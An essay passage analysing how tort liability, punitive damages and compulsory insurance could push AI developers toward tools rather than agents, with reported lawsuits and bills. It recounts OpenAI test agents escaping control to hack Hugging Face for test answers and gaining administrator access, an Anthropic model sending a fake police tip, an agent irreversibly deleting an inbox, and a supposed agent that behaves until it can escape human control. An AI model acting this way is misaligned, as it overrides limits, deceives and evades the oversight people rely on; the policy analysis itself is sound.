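S is the punitive award to one victim, and N is the expected harm that the firm could never pay for, here $80 million a year. C_P is that victim's compensation, and C_T is the total compensation the firm expects to pay for smaller accidents in a year. E_P measures how closely the kind of accident that harmed the victim is tied to the disaster. It equals 1 if precautions that halve such accidents also halve the risk of disaster, and 0 if they don't affect that risk. E_A is the average of this measure over all the firm's smaller accidents.

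Suppose a near miss happens once every ten years on average and does $50 million of damage to a single bank, so near misses cost an average of $5 million a year. The agent also makes routine mistakes, unrelated to the disaster, that cost another $5 million a year. C_T is then $10 million, and E_A is 0.5. The bank receives 80 × (50 / 10) × (1 / 0.5), or $800 million, while the victims of routine mistakes receive only compensation.

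The bank would collect 16 times its loss. US courts could not easily award this today, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

Somebody would also have to estimate N, the cost of disasters that haven't happened. Weil suggests testing what a model can do and how likely it is to do it, then letting experts argue over the results before a jury. He told Filan that juries' estimates needn't be precise as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because firms respond to the damages they expect. In a commentary for LawAI, he calls the task a "formidable epistemic challenge" but says it isn't unique to liability. But the test results may not exist. Ramakrishnan warns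 that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangers, since a record of what they knew helps victims prove their case and win punitive damages.

It may also be hard to tell whether a small loss was a near miss. The reporter lost $31 worth of groceries, but Haykel notes that the same failure might have let the agent spend far more.

The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If they happened in only 4% of years, each award would have to be $2 billion, which is everything the firm has. If they were any rarer, the judgment-proof problem would return. At 1%, the firm would expect to pay $20 million for near misses and $20 million for the disaster, exactly what it gains from the agent. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times larger than anyone can insure. With only ten, punitive damages probably wouldn't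 deter the most extreme risks.

A firm could also get rid of the near misses and leave the disaster just as likely. Weil admitted this in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he relies on the E terms in the formula to prevent it. At first they do, because if the firm halves the number of near misses without making the disaster less likely, each award doubles and the firm saves nothing. But once near misses happen in fewer than 4% of years, the firm can't pay the larger awards, and every near miss it prevents saves it money. The AI might even avoid near misses on its own. Weil describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it sees a chance to break free of human control. Such an agent would be among the most dangerous, but it would cause no near misses to sue over.

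### When the agent is safe enough

Suppose all of this works and the firm has to pay for the full expected harm. It then finds checks that cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.3%. It now expects to pay $30 million in damages, plus $5 million for the checks. The agent still adds $40 million, so the firm builds it.

Weil would be happy with this, since his advice to developers under strict liability is "Make your systems safe enough to justify the liability exposure they create." Anyone who supports the tool-only norm because agents cause accidents should be fairly happy too, because the agent now does more good than harm and liability would have kept it off the market while it was dangerous.

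But Buterin also fears that machines will end up making all the decisions, and an agent could help bring that about without injuring anyone, so nobody could sue. Weil concedes that liability can't deal with harms spread across a whole society, such as AI interference in elections, and a gradual loss of control over decisions is even more diffuse.

The agent could also become the better choice without becoming safer. If it earned $120 million a year more than the tool instead of $40 million, the firm would build it even if it had to pay the full $100 million in expected damages. In a 2025 METR study that Haykel cites, the length of tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every seven months, so the advantage of agents over tools may be growing quickly. More capable agents could also do more damage, which would raise the expected payments, but only until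 the firm runs out of money. Liability can favor tools for a long time only if agents get more dangerous at least as fast as they get more useful, and if someone can still afford to pay for the damage.

A legislature could instead charge a yearly fee for every agent, whether or not the agent hurts anyone. It would then need an official definition of an agent and inspectors to apply it. A fee high enough to make everyone choose tools would also amount to a ban.

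## Who pays under current law when an agent causes harm?

Liability can deter developers only if courts will make them pay, and US courts have barely begun to decide who is liable when an agent does harm without being told to. The main test case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets.

The attack lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part, while *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), by the Taiwanese journalist 葉, puts the number at about 1,200. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other datasets, models or applications. OpenAI said the incident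 did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

That is little damage for such a large attack. If Hugging Face sued for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, the damages probably wouldn't be large enough to change OpenAI's plans. The incident is closer to one of Weil's near misses, because people were alarmed by the harm the same behavior could do elsewhere. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave the examples of an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

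It was not the only incident. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists later discoveries of attacks by OpenAI's agents on databases of code that many applications depend on, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

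### California's suit

The largest case so far began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, which Bonta alleges was misleading. He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also claims public nuisance, a very old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Lawyers traditionally used it against things like blocked roads and foul smells. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the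 internet.

Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of those incidents.

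*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If each of a million misled customers were one violation, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and to give up any profits from the practices. Those profits may be hard to identify, because the experimental models were not yet on sale.

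The court order he is asking for could matter more than the money. A judge who ordered OpenAI to end the nuisance would have to say, at least in general terms, how the company may test agents, though the order would not bind its rivals.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. If every lab has the same problem, OpenAI can argue that it was about as careful as anyone else. But people who want developers to build only tools could use the same fact to argue that building agents is itself the problem.

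### A private suit, and a defense that California abolished

Seven weeks earlier, on September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI in the same court, naming the same two defendants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which bans knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Both suits are still at an early stage, and Hugging Face brought neither.

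Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law is meant to block the defense LASST expects from OpenAI, that the agents did the hacking rather than the company.

This rules out one defense, but it doesn't by itself make anybody liable. A defendant can still argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly to blame. The computer crime law still requires that OpenAI acted knowingly. If OpenAI argues that nobody at the company knew about the break-in, the court will have to decide whether that is a denial of knowledge, which the law allows, or the forbidden defense in different words.

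Smalley mentions several other suits against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June, alleging that it knew its product could harm consumers. A chatbot that only answers when someone writes to it is Tool AI, so a developer that builds only tools can still be sued.

### Nobody meant to do it

The problem of knowledge is even greater under federal law. After the July attack, many lawyers looked first to the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that it may not help because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. No human at OpenAI directed or suggested the attack. Leonard Bailey, former head of a cybersecurity unit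 at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the CFAA as it stands.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, you would have something like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. US law can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits on the job, because the employee's intent counts as the company's. An AI agent has no intent that a court would recognize, so there is none to attribute to the company.

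Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, thinks companies will soon lose this argument, because only the first company whose agent hacked someone could say it didn't know that agents did such things. By the third or fourth incident, he argues, the hacking is at least knowing. OpenAI's 80 losses of control help his case, but I doubt it would satisfy a criminal court. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people this year, but it isn't guilty of homicide, because it doesn't know about any particular crash in advance. Kajunju's point works better in a negligence case, where the victim only has to show that the company should have foreseen the danger and guarded against it.

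The CFAA therefore oddly favors agents over tools, since a criminal who uses a tool to break into a company is guilty of hacking, but perhaps nobody is guilty if an agent breaks in without being told to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

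The actuary Li is much less worried. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li writes that the principle "is not in serious dispute": AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, so the law treats them as tools and attributes what they do to their owners. Li and Weil disagree less than it seems. Attributing an act to a company is enough when liability depends only on what happened or on whether the company was careful, but not when it also depends on what somebody knew or wanted, as it does under hacking law.

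To get around the gap, Ohm recommends civil suits for negligence, along with action by the Federal Trade Commission against unfair or deceptive practices. But US courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money. That rule might exclude Hugging Face's staff costs and the cost of the electricity customer's extra year of contract.

### Builder or operator?

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no court has to choose between builder and operator in that case. In ordinary use, the two are usually different parties. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to any harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models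 Gone Rogue*).

The clearest ruling so far comes from employment law. Workday sells software that screens job applicants, and a rejected applicant sued it for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed, holding that both Workday and the employers who use its software could be directly liable, as Li recounts. In May 2025 the case became a nationwide collective action. The ruling suggests that a vendor can't avoid liability just by blaming its customer. But discrimination law can punish a biased result that nobody intended, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday did anything wrong.

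It is harder to work out who should pay when the agent is open source. OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on its user's own computer and can read email, manage calendars and run commands there. Li describes how it irreversibly deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI lab. Researchers also found 341 malicious add-ons in a marketplace for the agent, which compromised more than 9,000 installations. If a compromised agent emptied a stranger's bank account, the stranger could blame the user who installed it, the volunteers who wrote it, the marketplace or the criminal behind the add-on. The criminal is the most to blame but also the hardest to find, and the user, who is the easiest to find, may have little money. Li adds that these agents leave little record of what they did and don't behave the same way twice, so a victim may struggle to prove which of these people caused the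 loss.

Developers don't know how courts will decide either. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

### The White House prefers lawsuits to rules

The Trump administration has relied heavily on this unsettled law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws will do more for safety than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". President Trump added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

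This sounds like what people who distrust licensing want, since nobody needs permission to build and those who do harm pay for it. But Bessent described creators as if they were already liable, and nobody knows whether they are when an agent causes the harm. If the administration wants liability to replace rules, a new law or years of court cases will have to settle who is liable and for what, and the administration is reluctant to support a new law.

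In the meantime the administration has relied on pressure. On September 29 AI executives signed a White House document accepting that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", so presumably no court can enforce it. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the fake tip, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents at once and remedy any harm, but didn't specify what would happen if they failed to. The signed promises might still matter in court. Bonta is suing OpenAI partly over public assurances about safety that he alleges were false, and another attorney general could use the September document in the same way.

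### Two bills about agents

To close the intent gap, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in the Senate (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the CFAA so that operators and developers of agents could face criminal charges and civil suits over hacking.

The senators' bill would require a prosecutor or plaintiff to prove different things against operators and developers. According to 葉, who gives the fullest account, an operator would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Before the senators published the bill,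 Hawley had described the test for developers as reckless design, which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards.

Hugging Face would have a fairly simple case against OpenAI as developer. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they could hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections from models while experimenting with them. OpenAI could answer that it was relying on an isolated testing environment instead, and a jury would have to decide whether that was enough.

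Murphy says executives could go to prison under the bill, but even that threat wouldn't make many companies choose tools over agents. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, however many agents it sold. The bill also covers only harm from hacking, so it wouldn't apply if an agent signed a bad contract or deleted someone's inbox.

The CLAIM Act, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would go further by making developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A third party whose bank account an agent had emptied would presumably still have to prove that the developer's agent did it, but not that the developer was careless. Ohm has also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for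 AI developers. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for catastrophes, arguing that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

Neither bill is law. Trahan released the CLAIM Act in October 2026 as a discussion draft. Hawley had also sponsored an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. That bill, which hasn't passed either, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

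### Europe's new product law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law specifically about liability for AI, the AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that the fault caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

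The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one seems likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

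When a court decides whether a product is defective under the directive, it must consider whether the product can keep learning or acquire new features after its sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. A developer would therefore find it hard to defend an agent by arguing that its behavior was unexpected.

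But the directive would give Hugging Face nothing, because only individuals can claim and OpenAI hadn't put the experimental models on the market. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss or corruption of data, excluding property used only for work and data used even partly for work. The electricity customer couldn't claim for her two-year contract, since she lost only money. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos could claim in principle, but not against the volunteers who wrote a free agent like OpenClaw, because the directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

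### Which rules are harder on agents?

Suppose a company sells a tool and an agent that can do the same damage, but a person approves the harmful step only when using the tool. Some of these rules would give the company a reason to prefer the tool, but others would not.

| Rule | Status | What the other side must prove | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law (CFAA) | In force | Somebody knowingly accessed a computer without permission | Favors the agent |
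| California Civil Code 1714.46 | In force since January 2026 | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Removes an excuse that only an agent's developer or user could have |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced in the Senate | Developer: lack of reasonable safeguards. Operator: knowledge of the agent's recklessness | Favors the tool, for hacking only |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Harm, but not carelessness | Favors the tool, if it covers only agents |
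| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | A product liability claim | Roughly neutral |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | A defect that caused injury or certain other damage | Slightly favors the tool |

Even without new legislation, ordinary negligence law may also be somewhat harder on developers of agents than on developers of tools, because a tool's developer can try to shift the blame to the person who approved the harmful step. A customer who reads and signs a two-year contract will have trouble blaming the software. If an agent signed it for her, the developer can't argue that she approved it. The size of this difference depends on how much weight courts give an approval, and many users approve things without reading them.

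The CLAIM Act could do the most to favor tools, but it's unclear whether it is meant to. Wu describes it as a bill about harm that developers' agents cause. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a bill for people harmed by AI systems and doesn't mention agents. If it covers all AI, developers would face strict liability for tools too, so they would gain less by building tools instead of agents. If it covers only agents, every developer facing liability will want to show that its product is a tool, and a court will have to decide whether one click on a 200-step plan counts as a person's approval.

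## How would compulsory insurance make insurers regulate AI agents?

Even if courts settle who is liable for harm an agent causes, the developer may not have enough money to compensate all the victims of a large accident. Under compulsory insurance, an insurer would have to pay them, so it would have a financial reason to care what the developer builds. Some legal scholars think insurers could do much of a regulator's work this way.

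Cristian Trout has worked out the idea for AI in unusual detail. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that offers insurance and safety standards for AI agents, so he isn't a neutral party. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says AIUC did not fund the research. He also sees little reason to force anyone to buy cover for small product accidents, the kind of cover that startups like AIUC sell.

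### What an insurer can demand

An insurer can start by choosing which developers to cover, based on their safety tests, security and record. If the law made cover compulsory, a developer that no insurer would accept could not legally operate, which starts to resemble licensing.

If an insurer agrees to cover an agent, it sets a premium, and it can charge more when the risk is higher. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers US nuclear plants, charges plants more if they do badly in its inspections. An AI insurer might charge less for an agent that can only read email than for one that can also spend money.

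Insurers can also write conditions into the policy. Cyber insurers often insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Trout imagines AI insurers insisting on defenses against prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an AI system. For supporters of the tool-only norm, the most useful condition would be that a person approves certain steps, because an agent that needed approval for enough of its actions would become a tool. The electricity customer's agent, for example, might have to ask her before it signed a contract longer than a year.

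Insurers can also monitor customers after selling them a policy. Some car insurers offer possible discounts to drivers who let them monitor their driving. A US study cited in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, found that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and that they became 30% safer after they did. AI may be easier to test than many things that insurers cover. Trout points out that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which they can't do with a nuclear plant.

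Finally, the insurer can refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms, for instance through gross negligence. This gives the developer a reason to follow them after signing. But if the developer can't pay either, the loss falls on the victims, whom compulsory insurance is supposed to protect.

### The $10 billion accident, insured

Premiums could change the decision of the firm worth $2 billion. Its agent would earn $40 million a year more than a tool but add a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. Without insurance, the firm built the agent because it expected to pay only $20 million a year for that risk.

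Now suppose that the law requires cover and the insurer charges a fair premium, equal to what it expects to pay out. The insurer pays victims first, and the firm pays whatever it can of the rest. The tool carries no risk of this disaster, so the firm faces these costs only if it builds the agent:

| Required cover | Premium per year | Firm's own expected loss per year | Total per year | Better choice |
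|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million | Agent |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million | Agent |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | No difference |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | Tool |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | Tool |

Any requirement above $2 billion makes the tool the better choice. The managers' own beliefs about the risk also matter less, because an insurer that puts the chance of disaster at 1% will charge the firm $100 million for full cover whether they agree or not.

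The firm could also make the agent safer. In the earlier example, checks costing $5 million a year cut the chance of disaster to 0.3%. If the insurer believes the checks work, the premium for $3 billion of cover falls from $30 million to $9 million. The firm's own expected loss falls to $6 million. The agent then costs the firm $20 million in all, so the firm builds it. Like liability, a well-priced premium favors tools only while agents are dangerous.

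This works only if the insurer charges more for the agent than for the tool. Suppose it can't judge the risk and charges every AI developer a percentage of revenue. If the agent makes its extra $40 million by cutting costs, neither revenue nor the premium rises. A firm with $10 billion of cover would then lose nothing in the disaster and pay nothing extra for the agent. Insurance would remove the firm's only deterrent, so it would come out $40 million ahead by building the agent, compared with $20 million without insurance.

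This is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A US fund that pays for oil spills has a similar flaw, since most of its income comes from a tax that is the same for each barrel however careful the company is. Trout expects national funds like this to create the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance.

One remedy, which Weil prefers, is insurance that starts paying only after the developer's own assets have run out. In the example, the developer would lose its $2 billion and the insurer would pay the other $8 billion. The developer would still face $20 million a year in expected losses, even if the insurer had set the premium badly.

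Trout is less worried about crude premiums, because premiums that rise with a company's size or the scale of its AI deployment at least discourage it from doing too much of a risky thing. That defense is reasonable if the aim is to slow the whole industry, but such premiums don't support the tool-only norm, because a developer of tools would pay as much as a developer of agents with the same revenue. To favor tools, the insurer would have to charge for something that agents do more of, such as hours of unattended work.

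### When insurance does more good than harm

Insurance can create moral hazard even when the insurer prices it fairly well. Trout argues that the insurer's efforts can more than make up for this only if something was already pushing companies to take too little care. If every company already weighed every risk correctly, the insurer would have nothing to improve.

The problem usually cited is the judgment-proof problem, which the $2 billion firm has. Trout was surprised to find that it probably isn't the main problem for the largest AI developers. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so insurance would add little to what they already stand to lose. Many startups, however, could go bankrupt over a $20 billion judgment. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI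 and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That isn't strong evidence, but it is hard to disagree with.

He thinks several other problems matter more. Developers are racing for a market that their leaders believe will decide the future, and preventing a very rare disaster wins them few customers. Safety research costs a lot up front, and rivals can copy the results. One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power in 1979, so each would like the others to pay for caution. Startup founders also tend to be optimists, and the fastest may be the one who most underestimates the danger.

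An insurer is in a better position on most of these counts. It doesn't care which of its customers outcompetes the others. If it covers the whole industry, it benefits from safety research no matter which developer uses it. Regulators also make it plan for rare disasters. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable risks with 99.5% confidence. Trout claims only that insurers could set a minimum level of safety, not that they would find the ideal one.

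He expects them to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt strangers, since customers already punish a developer whose product keeps harming them.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made it worse, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage. A small policy doesn't justify the cost of a careful inspection, so moral hazard is more likely to outweigh the insurer's efforts to reduce risk. The same can happen if harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, because the careless customer may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

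Negligence law can create another moral hazard. An insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its customer avoid blame for them, and legal defense sometimes costs less than making the product safer. Strict liability leaves less to argue about, so Trout thinks it works better with insurance.

### A narrow mandate and a shared insurer

Trout compares two possible laws. The worse one would require many developers and deployers to each buy perhaps $100 million of cover against all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for these customers with cheap policies and wait to work out the right price from later claims. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

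The better law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to specific catastrophes, such as an agent bringing down critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. That is the break-even point in the example, so the firm would prefer the tool only if it had to buy somewhat more.

Insurers might not want to sell that much cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout thinks a few would offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of the insured amount each year, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. At 6%, $400 million of cover would cost the firm $24 million a year. Added to its own expected loss of $20 million, this would be enough to make the firm choose the tool. But an insurer that knew little about the risk might charge almost as much to cover the tool, and only the difference between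 the two premiums affects the choice.

The largest developers could get around the shortage by insuring themselves through a pure captive, an insurer that is owned by a firm and covers only that firm. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. Trout would not let developers use pure captives to meet the insurance requirement. A captive's losses are its owner's losses, so it has no independent reason to doubt an optimistic owner. Captives would also leave smaller developers to pay very high premiums or go without cover.

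Trout would rather have the developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. No single member would control the board, and any surplus would go back to the members. The mutual could borrow their engineers to judge the risks and do safety research that benefits all of them. If developers failed to set one up, the government could force insurance companies to cover them through a joint pool. He expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents, which would give developers a reason to choose the mutual.

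Either insurer would almost certainly be a monopoly. Trout counts this as an advantage because competitors couldn't take the benefits of its safety work. People who distrust central control may not be very reassured by a single insurer for the whole frontier, even one outside the government. A mutual would also belong to the companies that sell agents. It would want its members to sell safer agents but have little reason to want them to stop selling agents.

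### Brick houses, boilers and reactors

Insurers have helped make dangerous technologies safer before. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives Philadelphia as its first example. The city's population grew tenfold in the 1700s while its wooden houses kept burning down. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual there in 1752, and it encouraged builders to use brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, so they have the same commercial interest as Trout.

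Electricity created new fire risks, and in 1894 fire insurers backed a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Insurers also built the inspection systems behind boiler safety. In 1959 car insurers set up an institute that went on to rate how well cars protect people in crashes, and they later lobbied for airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century, but the institute existed for less than half of that time, and better roads and medicine presumably helped too.

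The best figure comes from US workplaces, where injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. States had made employers clearly liable for injuries to their workers in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Trout credits better technology as well as better safety practices, and it's unclear how much injury rates would have fallen without insurers.

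Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring against a rare AI disaster. In the 1950s utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, made clear who was liable, and backed private insurers with government money.

The insurers then had to price an accident that had hardly ever happened. A 1981 study worked backward from their premiums and found that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's own 1975 report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Across the 95 reactors the US scheme covers today, the insurers' rate would mean an accident about every four years, and the government's about one every two centuries. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of that accuracy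 could be hindsight, since the 1981 study came out two years after Three Mile Island, though Trout says that insurers were already pricing the risk well in the 1970s.

Accurate pricing did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened when American Nuclear Insurers already covered nuclear plants against claims by the public. Afterward the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and spread good practice, and a mutual insurer that requires its members to belong to the institute. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by leaking damning information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's license. The most impressive case of regulation by insurers therefore had a central licensing authority behind it.

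The act also limits how much the industry must pay after an accident. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this limit helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. In its 2021 review of the act for Congress, the NRC recommended only modest changes and valued the act for settling the public's claims promptly and fairly.

These insurers made houses, factories, cars and reactors safer, which helped the new technology spread. None of them tried to keep people from using it. Trout and colleagues expect the same with AI, because wider adoption gives insurers a new market. Insurers are therefore good allies in preventing accidents caused by agents, but they are unlikely to help stop developers from building agents.

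### Insurers instead of auditors

Several US bills would have private auditors check AI developers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay the auditors, who would be lenient to keep the developers' business. He would give the job to insurers, who lose money if they are lenient with a dangerous customer. An insurer could still hire the same experts that an auditor would.

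The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. Weil says neither task requires officials to know which AI models are safe. That seems a little optimistic, because officials would have to decide whether a developer needs $1 billion of cover or $10 billion, and in the example that amount determines whether the firm builds an agent or a tool.

Weil argues, against critics who say AI is too new to price, that insurers don't need to know the exact probability of a disaster, only a premium at which they would cover it. Insurers covered satellite launches before any satellites had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. For AI, they would look at how much computing power went into training a model, how it did in safety tests and how widely the developer deployed it. They would charge more if the risk was unclear, so developers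 would save money by making their systems easier to inspect.

Insurers' experience of Covid partly supports Weil. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and got through Covid fairly well, according to Trout, but companies that insured businesses against interruptions had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers seem to price a danger reasonably well once they have thought of it, but AI agents may do harm in ways nobody has foreseen.

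Another objection is that AI changes too fast for a policy to keep up. Weil answers that most commercial policies last only a year, and that AI policies would cover a developer's whole business instead of a particular model. A new assessment would follow a big change, such as training a new frontier model, releasing its weights or finding abilities that earlier tests had missed. Insurers do something similar for workplace injuries, basing the premium on an employer's estimated payroll and correcting it at the end of the year.

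Weil doesn't include turning a tool into an agent among his triggers, though an insurer could add it. Without it, a premium based on training would be the same for the tool and the agent. A law could avoid this problem by requiring insurance only for agents. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposed mandatory insurance for certain uses of AI and stricter rules for agents. If the $2 billion firm had to pay a $50 million premium for selling agents and nothing for selling tools, it would choose tools, even if the insurer had no idea how dangerous the firm's agent was. But a $50 million premium would also give developers a strong reason to relabel their agents as tools.

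### Losses too big for any insurer

Weil concedes that insurance doesn't work for the very worst disasters, because an insurer, like the developer, can't lose more than it has. The US lost an estimated $16 trillion to Covid, while all of the country's property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital.

Suppose the firm's agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, as before. But if the firm buys $20 billion of cover, about the most anyone can get, the fair premium is only $2 million a year and the firm's own expected loss is $200,000, so it would build the agent.

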